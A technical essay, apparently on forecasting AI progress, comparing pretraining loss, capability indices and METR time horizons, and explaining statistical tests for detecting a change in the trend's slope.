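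Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. If the loss keeps falling at roughly its 2026 pace, OpenAI's internal models will reach that range in early 2027. Nobody, including Pachocki, knows what they will be able to do at that point. He reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, but no one had predicted that this would happen at that loss. thezvi also doubts the episode shows that the lower loss caused the advance, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

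Loss has a floor, much as a test score has a ceiling. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss left, and nobody knows how much. The assumed floor changes how large an improvement looks. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by 0.029 from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model. If the floor is 0.30, the older step removed 12% of the loss above the floor and the newer one removed 6%. If the floor is 0.65, the figures are 24% and 26%. Pachocki acknowledges that the curve will flatten near the floor even if models keep getting much more capable.

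### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection to relying on it is that it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, lists the values in his charts, which show each model's loss alongside its score on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI.

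Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. They scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A forecast from loss would have been no change, and the index rose by more than ten points in eight months. ("Claude 3.6" is the usual nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score of 132.9 suggests that Anthropic gives the value of 130 to the June version, as Epoch AI does, contrary to what Todd had heard.)

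The OpenAI models allow a more demanding test. A line can be drawn through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. On that line, the AECI rises by 10 points as the loss falls by 0.028, or 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. The table compares the line with three reasoning models.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Score predicted from loss | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
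| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 127 (fitted) | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (fitted) | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 127 | −15.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 128 | −21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | 178 | +2 |

Loss gets even the order wrong. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less.

The accurate prediction for GPT-6.2 Astra was probably luck. Like o1 and o3, it is a reasoning model, so the line should have underestimated its score as it did theirs. An analyst who had learned from o3 to add 21 points for reasoning would have predicted 199, 23 points too high. The original line left out reinforcement learning and overestimated the gain from a lower loss, and the two errors canceled. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose only 1.9 points for each 0.01 drop in loss, and some of that rise must have come from further reinforcement learning.

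A line drawn through two models is weak evidence. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, and improvements in later training may explain some of its lead. Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations and its own in the best internal ones, which may have lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score. But a METR analysis from 24 November, summarised by 机器之心, supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as before, without a comparable speed-up on the ECI. The AECI scores show the same mismatch. OpenAI gained about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, when its loss barely changed, and about 17 points a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, when its loss fell by 0.141.

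### What reinforcement learning changes

A simple way to write the relation is

gain in capability = m × (fall in loss) + gain from later training

where m is the number of index points that a unit of loss is worth. For the three Sonnets the first term is zero, and the second accounts for the whole rise. A forecast from loss alone assumes that the second term stays constant.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token of existing text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching an answer that passes a check, by whatever route. A model can learn to plan, test its work and start again without getting better at predicting the next token. Developers also report the loss of the base model, measured before reinforcement learning, so two products built on the same base have the same reported loss however much they differ. That would explain the identical figures for GPT-4o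 and o1. Pachocki himself lists as a weakness of his measure that reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A forecaster who sees a much better base model can expect a more capable product, because the developer already knows how to apply its post-training methods to it. But if the base model hasn't improved, the forecaster can't conclude from this that the product won't.

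Loss is a better yardstick over short periods in which post-training changes little. Fable 5, from June 2026, had a loss of 0.250 and an AECI of 169.9, and Anthropic's strongest internal model in November had 0.225 and 186.3. The five other models from August to November for which 机器之心 gives both numbers lie within 3.5 AECI points of the line through those two, though some of this agreement is automatic because both numbers improve with time. There are still small reversals, such as an internal model from August that scored 1.6 points below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss (0.238 against 0.243). If the line is extended back to a loss of 0.279, it gives an AECI of 151, which is 10 to 21 points above the three Sonnets' scores. Analysts therefore have to re-estimate the relation between loss and AECI whenever developers change post-training.

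The published losses are also evidence about what sped up Anthropic's progress. METR gave most of the credit to AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, offers a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's slope on the public index roughly doubled once, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025.

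Anthropic's loss fell during its speed-up, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 by November, whereas OpenAI's stayed flat in 2024. Better pretraining must therefore have contributed to Anthropic's speed-up, although reinforcement learning may have contributed more. The losses don't show how much AI helped, because it could have assisted with either stage.

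### Tokenisers, test text and gaming

Loss per token depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokeniser that produces fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser needed 10% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.904 × 0.9 ≈ 0.81 on the old scale. Loss would then have fallen by about 0.10 after GPT-4, where the graph looks flat. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 would still be valid if all three share a tokeniser.

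The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this for comparisons between companies. Microsoft could already compare its models with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. The base model of Microsoft's MAI-2 had a loss of 0.819, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

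The choice of text matters even with a common unit. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the graph because code made up so little of their training data that their loss on it would be a poor measure of their general ability. The same problem could affect newer models. If a developer adds more code to its training data, the drop in loss on code will overstate how much its models have improved at everything else.

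Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI forecasting, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. A small sample could easily produce the difference between 0.904 and 0.902, but it is unlikely to cause a fall of 0.14 when every model predicts the same text.

Anthropic's curve partly supports the shape, because it also has a flat stretch in 2024 and a later fall, but it bends much less. The loss of Claude models fell by about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 0.026 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2, the best released model, was only 0.013 below Mythos Preview, while the best internal model was 0.025 below it by November, a fall of about 0.042 a year. The evidence that Anthropic's loss fell faster after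 April therefore comes mainly from unreleased models. OpenAI's much sharper turn has no independent confirmation yet, and the obvious check would be to measure the same models on several other kinds of text.

Gaming would be a bigger problem if loss were used as a limit, because developers, who now have an incentive to make benchmark scores look high, would gain a reason to make the base model look weak. Kaplan describes several ways to do so, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or leaving a mismatch between the format of the training data and that of the test. None of these has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. A company could also move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, which the reported loss would not cover. Forecasters would then see a slowdown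 in pretraining that had not happened. An index of finished models is harder to understate, because a developer would have to make its product worse or report false results.

The two companies disagree less about measurement than their exchange might suggest. Pachocki wanted limits that also use other measurements, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside an index of finished models and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Loss is useful to forecasters mainly as an early warning, because a developer knows it before reinforcement learning starts, which may be months before anyone can run the finished model on a benchmark.

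### Training runs below 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used far fewer, and outsiders have usually guessed too high. These figures are surprisingly low compared with earlier extrapolations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that each GPT model had used about a hundred times as much compute as the last. That pattern would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ operations, which implies about 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Even if compute had grown only fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, it would have passed 10²⁶ operations in the second half of 2024. GPT-5 had already broken the pattern, since Epoch AI estimated that its pretraining took less compute than GPT-4.5's.

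Overestimates of compute distort the division of progress between compute and algorithms. If an analyst believes that a model took six times as much compute as it really did, the compute term in Ho and colleagues' equation is too large by

0.168 × ln 6 ≈ 0.30

which is a whole year of algorithmic progress at their central estimate. The coefficient of 0.168 is itself safe from this error, because Meta published the size and training data of the LLaMA models behind it.

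Overestimating every model's training compute by the same factor would not change the estimated growth rates. The growth rates would be wrong if that factor grew over time, as it would if an analyst assumed that compute grew fivefold each year while the actual runs stayed about the same size. In that extreme case, the 0.27 units a year that the equation attributes to compute would actually come from algorithms. The past trend would look the same, but the analyst, unaware that training runs had already stopped growing, would wrongly expect progress to slow by almost half when they did.

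It is unclear how far to correct other estimates. Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, and because it said only "most", a few runs could have been much larger. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, who made the same disclosure that day, has no access to other developers' data and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. It would therefore be a mistake to scale down every estimate for OpenAI or Google by the same factor.

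Compute remains important despite the disclosure. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final run. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. If so, a forecast based on the largest training run would miss most of the compute that drives progress. A shortage of compute for experiments could also slow algorithmic progress even if final runs stayed the same size.

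## From index points to task length and real work

Index points mean nothing outside the index, so forecasters often convert them into task lengths. The forecast then also depends on the relation between index points and task length, which can change when the models or the tests change.

### Converting capability into minutes

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. They picked about 60% of the models at random and fitted a straight line between capability C and the logarithm of the horizon, which gives

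time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

in minutes. On the other 40% of models, the fit had an R² of 0.85, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizon. For OpenAI's o3, with a C of 2.51, the formula gives 108 minutes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts its horizon at about 110. The match is looser for GPT-5, at 181 minutes against METR's original 137.

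Individual benchmarks generally predicted the horizon less well. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with data from only about ten models.

Ho and colleagues split the models at random, so the held-out ones came from the same years as the rest. The 0.85 therefore shows how well the line works for models from those years, not for later ones. Capability and horizon also both rise with release date, which would make them correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated.

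### How the conversion magnifies errors

The horizon doubles each time C rises by ln 2/3.69 ≈ 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the public index. The table applies this conversion to Ho and colleagues' slopes before and after the April 2024 break, and to their single trend for the whole period.

| Trend | Capability units a year | Growth of horizon in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.352 | 3.7-fold | 6.4 months |
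| Whole period | 0.55 | 7.6-fold | 4.1 months |
| After April 2024 | 0.689 | 12.7-fold | 3.3 months |

A forecaster who extended the older slope past the break would underestimate capability by 0.337 units after a year, making the horizon forecast too short by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.337) ≈ 3.5. That factor rises to 12 after two years and 42 after three. Converting to hours also magnifies measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which becomes a factor of 2.7 in hours.

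Ho and colleagues forecast a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028 and converted it into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is 11.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the yearly slope (0.45 to 0.67 units) produces almost exactly this ratio by itself, since the difference grows to 0.66 units over three years and exp(3.69 × 0.66) ≈ 11.4. The interval therefore seems to leave out uncertainty about the conversion.

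The unit is also easy to misread. At a capability of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks (168 hours each) or 48 working weeks (40 hours each). The published figure of 17 weeks makes sense only in calendar weeks, so a reader who assumes working weeks will underestimate the forecast fourfold.

METR's change of test suite in January 2026 shows how much the conversion from capability to task horizon can change. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 capability units apart. Between them, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one, so the coefficient on C rises from 3.1 to 3.9. Extended from the same GPT-5 horizon to a capability of 4.4, the new slope gives a horizon about four times as long as the old slope does. The new suite also raised GPT-5's own horizon by 55%, so the total difference is about sixfold.

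If the log of the horizon were a linear function of the index, both trends would have accelerated on the same date and by the same ratio. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration on the index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October of that year. Both estimates are rough enough that the difference could be noise, but someone who used the index to predict the horizons would have expected more than twice the acceleration Epoch AI found.

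### Predictions beyond METR's longest tasks

People are most tempted to convert index scores to time horizons when METR can't measure a model directly. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI read ECI scores off a chart in Anthropic's system card and fitted the log of METR's horizons to them. The fit had an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon.

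| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 50% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours | none by May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

The prediction for Mythos Preview lies inside METR's later interval, but this was an easy test to pass. Outside estimates put the model at 159 to 161 on the public index, which Ho and colleagues' formula converts to 12 to 17 hours, also inside the interval. The two conversions differ by a factor of about three, but METR's interval is too wide to show which is more accurate.

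The consultant had expected this problem, because the longest task in METR's suite took 30 hours. The 80% predictions are a better test, since METR has many tasks that take two to six hours.

The same post confirms that Anthropic at first assigned the index value of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reports that it corrected the error in the Opus 4.7 system card. A conversion fitted to the original scores would give wrong horizons for the corrected ones, even though no model had changed.

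### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are themselves a proxy for real work. In November 2026, Naam compared converted horizons with data on the research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI agents. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

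Another conversion in the same essay gives 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap is large under either conversion, but its size differs fourfold between them.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The values in the next table come from drawing METR's logistic curve through two points, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric mean (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

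| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 16 minutes for October is close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison, so his figure is a fair reading of OpenAI's data. The gap also doesn't depend on the 80% threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the public index, which Ho and colleagues' formula converts to about 57 hours. That is about 26 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

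Naam also argues that the gap is widening. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 4.5 points per doubling, seven months at that rate should have lengthened horizons 4.4-fold. The 50% horizon in the table grew 2.6-fold, a doubling time of five months, and the 80% horizon barely grew. But the 80% figures are much less certain, because they lie more than three doublings below the shorter of the two groups of tasks.

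### Are the two horizons comparable?

The companies and METR measure different things, and several of the differences make the gap look larger than it is. For example, they may base task lengths on people with different levels of familiarity with the work. METR mostly times contractors who are new to the code. On tasks from maintaining its own software, METR found that its staff were about ten times as fast as these contractors. OpenAI relies on an estimate of how long "a human" would take. If that human is one of its own researchers, a three-hour task at OpenAI could be a 30-hour task by METR's definition, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold.

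The two also judge success differently. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. In the six months before that report, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The later 46% and 35% count only tasks that agents completed alone, so they may exclude tasks that an agent got help with but would have finished anyway.

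Some requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam lists among the responses to his essay. Suppose 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's data can't succeed, perhaps because the researcher's idea doesn't work. The 80% horizon for October would then be 33 minutes on the remaining tasks, instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, agents could never reach 80% on the full set at any task length.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in those choices. The bias could go either way, because researchers stop delegating tasks they learn agents can't do, which raises the success rate, but also give better agents harder work, which lowers it.

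The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If those tasks were equally long, that gap would correspond to a 39-fold difference in horizon, which is larger than the difference between Naam's converted figure and OpenAI's. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists broader categories, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. A single horizon for "research" averages over all of these, so it changes with the mix of tasks.

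These differences make 33 a poor estimate of how much METR overstates AI's abilities, but they probably don't remove the gap. One reason to expect a gap, according to METR (2026), is that developers can train a model on any task that a program can score. To write such tasks without overstating the models' abilities, METR would have to make them more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although agents have automated parts of it.

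Naam's essay also responds to the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. His comparison can't show whether it is, because Anthropic has not published similar data. But a lead for Anthropic would not explain a gap for OpenAI's and Google's own models.

A constant gap affects a forecast less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. If horizons on real work double every five months instead, the delay is about two years and keeps growing. A tool with a short horizon can still be very useful. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model.

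### Does acceleration depend on the scale?

Gregory Lewis, who studied this question as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, has a more basic objection. He argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, one on which equal steps always represent equal amounts, as degrees of temperature do. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not that the gap between two weak models is the same size as the gap between two strong ones.

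Lewis's point is about changes that stretch one part of an index's scale more than another, not changes to its zero or unit, which leave a ratio of slopes the same. The table shows one model per year on index A, index B and the horizon. Index B equals index A up to 20, then rises two points for each further point of A. The horizon doubles with every ten-point rise in A.

| Year | Index A | Index B | Horizon (minutes) |
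|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 16 |

All three columns rank the models identically, but progress is steady on A, doubles its pace in year 2 on B, and accelerates every year when measured in minutes. Rescaling can also remove an acceleration. If we divide every gain after April 2024 on Ho and colleagues' scale by 1.95, the break disappears.

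Some comparisons hold however the index is stretched. If one developer goes from 130 to 150 in 14 months and another takes 17, the first was faster on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. But the frontier passes each level only once, so any claim that the whole field has accelerated compares progress over different parts of the scale, and stretching the scale can change the result.

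Lewis uses METR's horizon to show how odd the results can be. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 one of about twelve. If hours measured capability, the step from one to the other would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so a steady rise in ability would look exponential in hours. On METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks solved.

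Lewis also doubts that the index and the horizon are independent evidence of the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Scores on these benchmarks rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as scores on older ones. Similarly, the shortest tasks in METR's suite separate models less sharply than the longer ones. Progress would seem to speed up as models moved from the less sensitive tests or tasks to the more sensitive ones. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is a single test with no such change in sensitivity. That fits Lewis's account, though the test's short history could also explain why no acceleration was found.

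The best defence of a scale is that it predicts something else. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and physicists came to prefer the scale on which heat followed simple laws. Ho and colleagues' scale has some support of this kind. Capability rises linearly with log compute within a model family, and log horizon is roughly linear in capability. Stretching the scale unevenly would make both lines curve. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a model's capability also predicts its score with an average R² of 0.81.

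This support is weaker than it looks, since the index, the horizons and the benchmarks draw on similar kinds of task. Forecasts are a more demanding test. Suppose two people in the table's year 2 each extend a straight line, one on index A and the other on index B. Both predict a value of 40 for year 4. The forecast on A implies a horizon of 16 minutes, but the forecast on B implies 8 minutes, because 40 on B is equivalent to 30 on A. Choosing a scale therefore means choosing a forecasting model, and later measurements can show which was better.

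By this standard, the public index's trend has predicted later scores fairly well. Claude Fable 5.2's score in November 2026 was at the top of the range predicted by a straight line fitted in September. But when converted into hours, the index overstated both the level and the growth of agents' success on OpenAI's research tasks. So far, the evidence supports using the index to summarize tests with checkable answers, but not to measure research ability.

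Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad because they use units people care about. OpenAI, for example, asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but a rise from 20% to 40% of staff would have a definite meaning, unlike a rise of 20 index points.

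### One dimension of capability or several

Every conversion from an index assumes that one number describes a model well enough. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examined this assumption in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If this combination, called the first component, accounts for nearly all the variation, one number is enough.

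Across the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found 66% across 591 models. Krakauer then analysed four of the benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) separately by period.

| Period | Models | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
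| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models have begun to specialise, but warns that four models are too few to confirm it. The warning is important because four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would usually explain more than half of the variation even if the scores were random.

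Saturation could produce the same fall. By late 2024 the best models were near the ceilings of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The remaining differences between their scores came increasingly from chance and faulty questions, so they were less likely to correlate across tests. A general factor can then seem to weaken only because the tests have stopped measuring it.

When Krakauer instead added models one at a time and kept all the earlier ones, the first component's share never fell below 90%. But newer models beat older ones on nearly every test, so pooling several years makes one dimension look dominant. After he removed the time trend from the five-benchmark data, the share dropped from 90% to 77%. This seems the most useful of his figures, because it suggests that a general factor is real but describes models of the same date less well than progress over several years.

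After removing the first component, Krakauer found that scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond still rose and fell together, as did scores on GSM8K and HumanEval, while most other pairs moved in opposite directions. The average correlation was −0.24, roughly what would be expected even without trade-offs between skills. When five tests count about equally in the first component, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to sum to nearly zero, which alone gives an average correlation of about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, though the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the second period and the third.

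Epoch AI's larger collection of scores also provides evidence for a second dimension. Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham in which two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched their capability score. The second combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, and Burnham called it "Claudiness" because this pattern is common in Claude models. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than predicted from its capability score, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

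This second dimension matters for the conversion into hours because METR's tasks are mostly programming. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the public index, so any formula based on the index alone gives them the same horizon. METR measured 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 on its newer suite. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but its direction is consistent with a separate programming skill. If developers put more of their training into programming, horizons could lengthen faster than the index rises, and a conversion fitted to earlier models would underestimate them.

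## How to detect a changed slope and correct the forecast

A forecast in points, hours or loss goes wrong fastest when the slope of the trend changes. Safety rules at Anthropic and other companies depend on noticing such a change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the three main AI companies all have thresholds for a speed-up in AI progress. Google DeepMind's, for example, refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Any such rule needs a baseline trend and a way to tell when the trend has changed.

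### Checking the test first

A saturated or faulty test can bend a trend even when capability grows steadily, so the forecaster should first examine the tasks that the best model still fails. If that model scores 80%, reaching 95% takes another 1.6 logits of capability, or 19 months at one logit a year. But if a tenth of the tasks are impossible, the highest possible score is 90%, and the best model would reach 95% of that maximum in ten months.

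Reviewing the failed tasks by hand gives an estimate of the ceiling, but on SWE-bench Verified the reviewers' estimate was far too low. The share of tasks that at least one model has solved provides a check, because the ceiling can't be lower than that share unless models memorised or guessed the answers.

Refitting an index without some of its benchmarks tests whether a changed slope depends on which benchmarks were included. Ho and colleagues found slopes of 0.35 units a year before the 2024 break and 0.69 after it. Both lie outside the range of 0.43 to 0.64 that they got by omitting benchmarks at random, so chance in the selection of benchmarks is unlikely to explain the change. Refitting without the newer benchmarks can reveal a shift in the kind of test people build, which random omissions can't, but it leaves the newest models with few scores in the informative middle range.

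The choice of models and benchmarks also affects the results. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the overall pace fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year and the estimated acceleration fell from 1.95 to about 1.7. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, even though no model's answers would change.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

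If the bend survives these checks, the next step is to ask whether chance could have produced it. The Chow test, from 1960, compares one line through all the scores with separate lines before and after a given date:

score = a + b·t + D·(δ₀ + δ₁·t) + error

D is 0 before the break and 1 after it, so δ₀ and δ₁ are the changes in the line's intercept and slope. If there was no break, both are zero. Stata's *estat sbknown*, a command in a statistics package, tests this against a chi-squared distribution. For small samples the usual statistic is

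F = [(R₁ − R₂)/2] / [R₂/(n − 4)]

where R₁ is the sum of squared errors around one line, R₂ is the sum around two, and n is the number of scores. The test is valid only if the date came from outside the scores, for example from the release of the first reasoning models.

Suppose an index has eight quarterly scores before a known break and four after it, with independent noise of 2 points in each. The slope rises from 3.9 to 7.2 points a quarter, about what Anthropic reported for a break at Claude Opus 4.5. The standard error of the difference between two separately fitted slopes is

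SE = 2·√(1/42 + 1/5) ≈ 0.95

The numbers 42 and 5 measure how spread out the dates are around their average in each period. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the four later scores, so a longer history before the break would barely reduce the standard error. The difference of 3.3 points is 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a change. With three later scores instead of four, the 5 becomes a 2, the standard error rises to 1.45, and the same difference is only 2.3 standard errors.

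| Scores after the break | Standard error of the slope difference | True difference in standard errors | Chance of detecting it at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.85 | 1.2 | 21% |
| 3 | 1.45 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 3.5 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 4.7 | over 99% |

The last column assumes the forecaster knows how noisy the scores are. Estimating the noise from the same eleven scores raises the required difference from 2.0 to 2.4 standard errors, and the chance of detection with three later scores drops to about half.

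Detecting a change in slope is also easier than measuring its size. With four later scores, a 95% interval for the slope ratio still runs from about 1.4 to 2.5.

Requiring the two lines to meet at the break makes the estimate more precise. The standard error falls to 0.73 with four later scores and 0.93 with three, about the same gain as from one extra quarter of data. But a jump in scores at the break then appears as a change in slope. In this example, a jump of 4.7 points, like the one on the public index when reasoning models arrived, would appear as a rise in slope of about 1.0 point a quarter.

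### Searching for the date

Forecasters usually notice a bend first and pick the break date afterwards, which invalidates the ordinary test. If there was no break, a test at any single date has a 5% chance of a false positive, and trying many dates and keeping the best result raises that chance. Andrews (1993) explains in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* that standard theory can't correct for this because a break date has no meaning if there was no break. Andrews worked out how large the biggest test statistic tends to be by chance. The table gives the 5% thresholds from the corrected version, Andrews (2003), for a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample.

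| Parameters that may change | Threshold, date known | Threshold, date searched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 11.72 |

With one parameter, the statistic is the square of the difference measured in standard errors, so the difference must reach 2.9 standard errors instead of 2.0. This is as strict as correcting for about 16 independent tests. As a rough guide, the higher threshold lowers the chance of detection in the quarterly example from 94% to 71% with four later scores, and from 63% to 25% with three.

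These thresholds are only approximate for a dozen points on a rising trend, because they come from large-sample theory for data without a trend. A safer method is to simulate many straight trends with the same dates and noise, run the whole search on each, and use the value that only 5% of them exceed as the threshold.

Leaving out the ends of the sample excludes the latest seven months of a four-year record from the search, and those months interest a forecaster most. Searching to within 5% of each end raises the one-parameter threshold from 8.68 to 9.71, and a break close to the end still has very few later scores to support it.

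*TasteVal* (2026) applies such a search to AI systems' skill at choosing experiments, expressed as a compute multiplier. At each release date with at least three models on either side, it fits separate lines to the log of the multiplier before and after that date, then places the break where the Chow statistic is largest. The doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it. The 95% interval for the later doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months if the analysis searches for the date again in each resample, but 2.3 to 4.8 months if it fixes the date at 11 December 2025. Treating the estimated date as known would therefore make the interval about a quarter too narrow.

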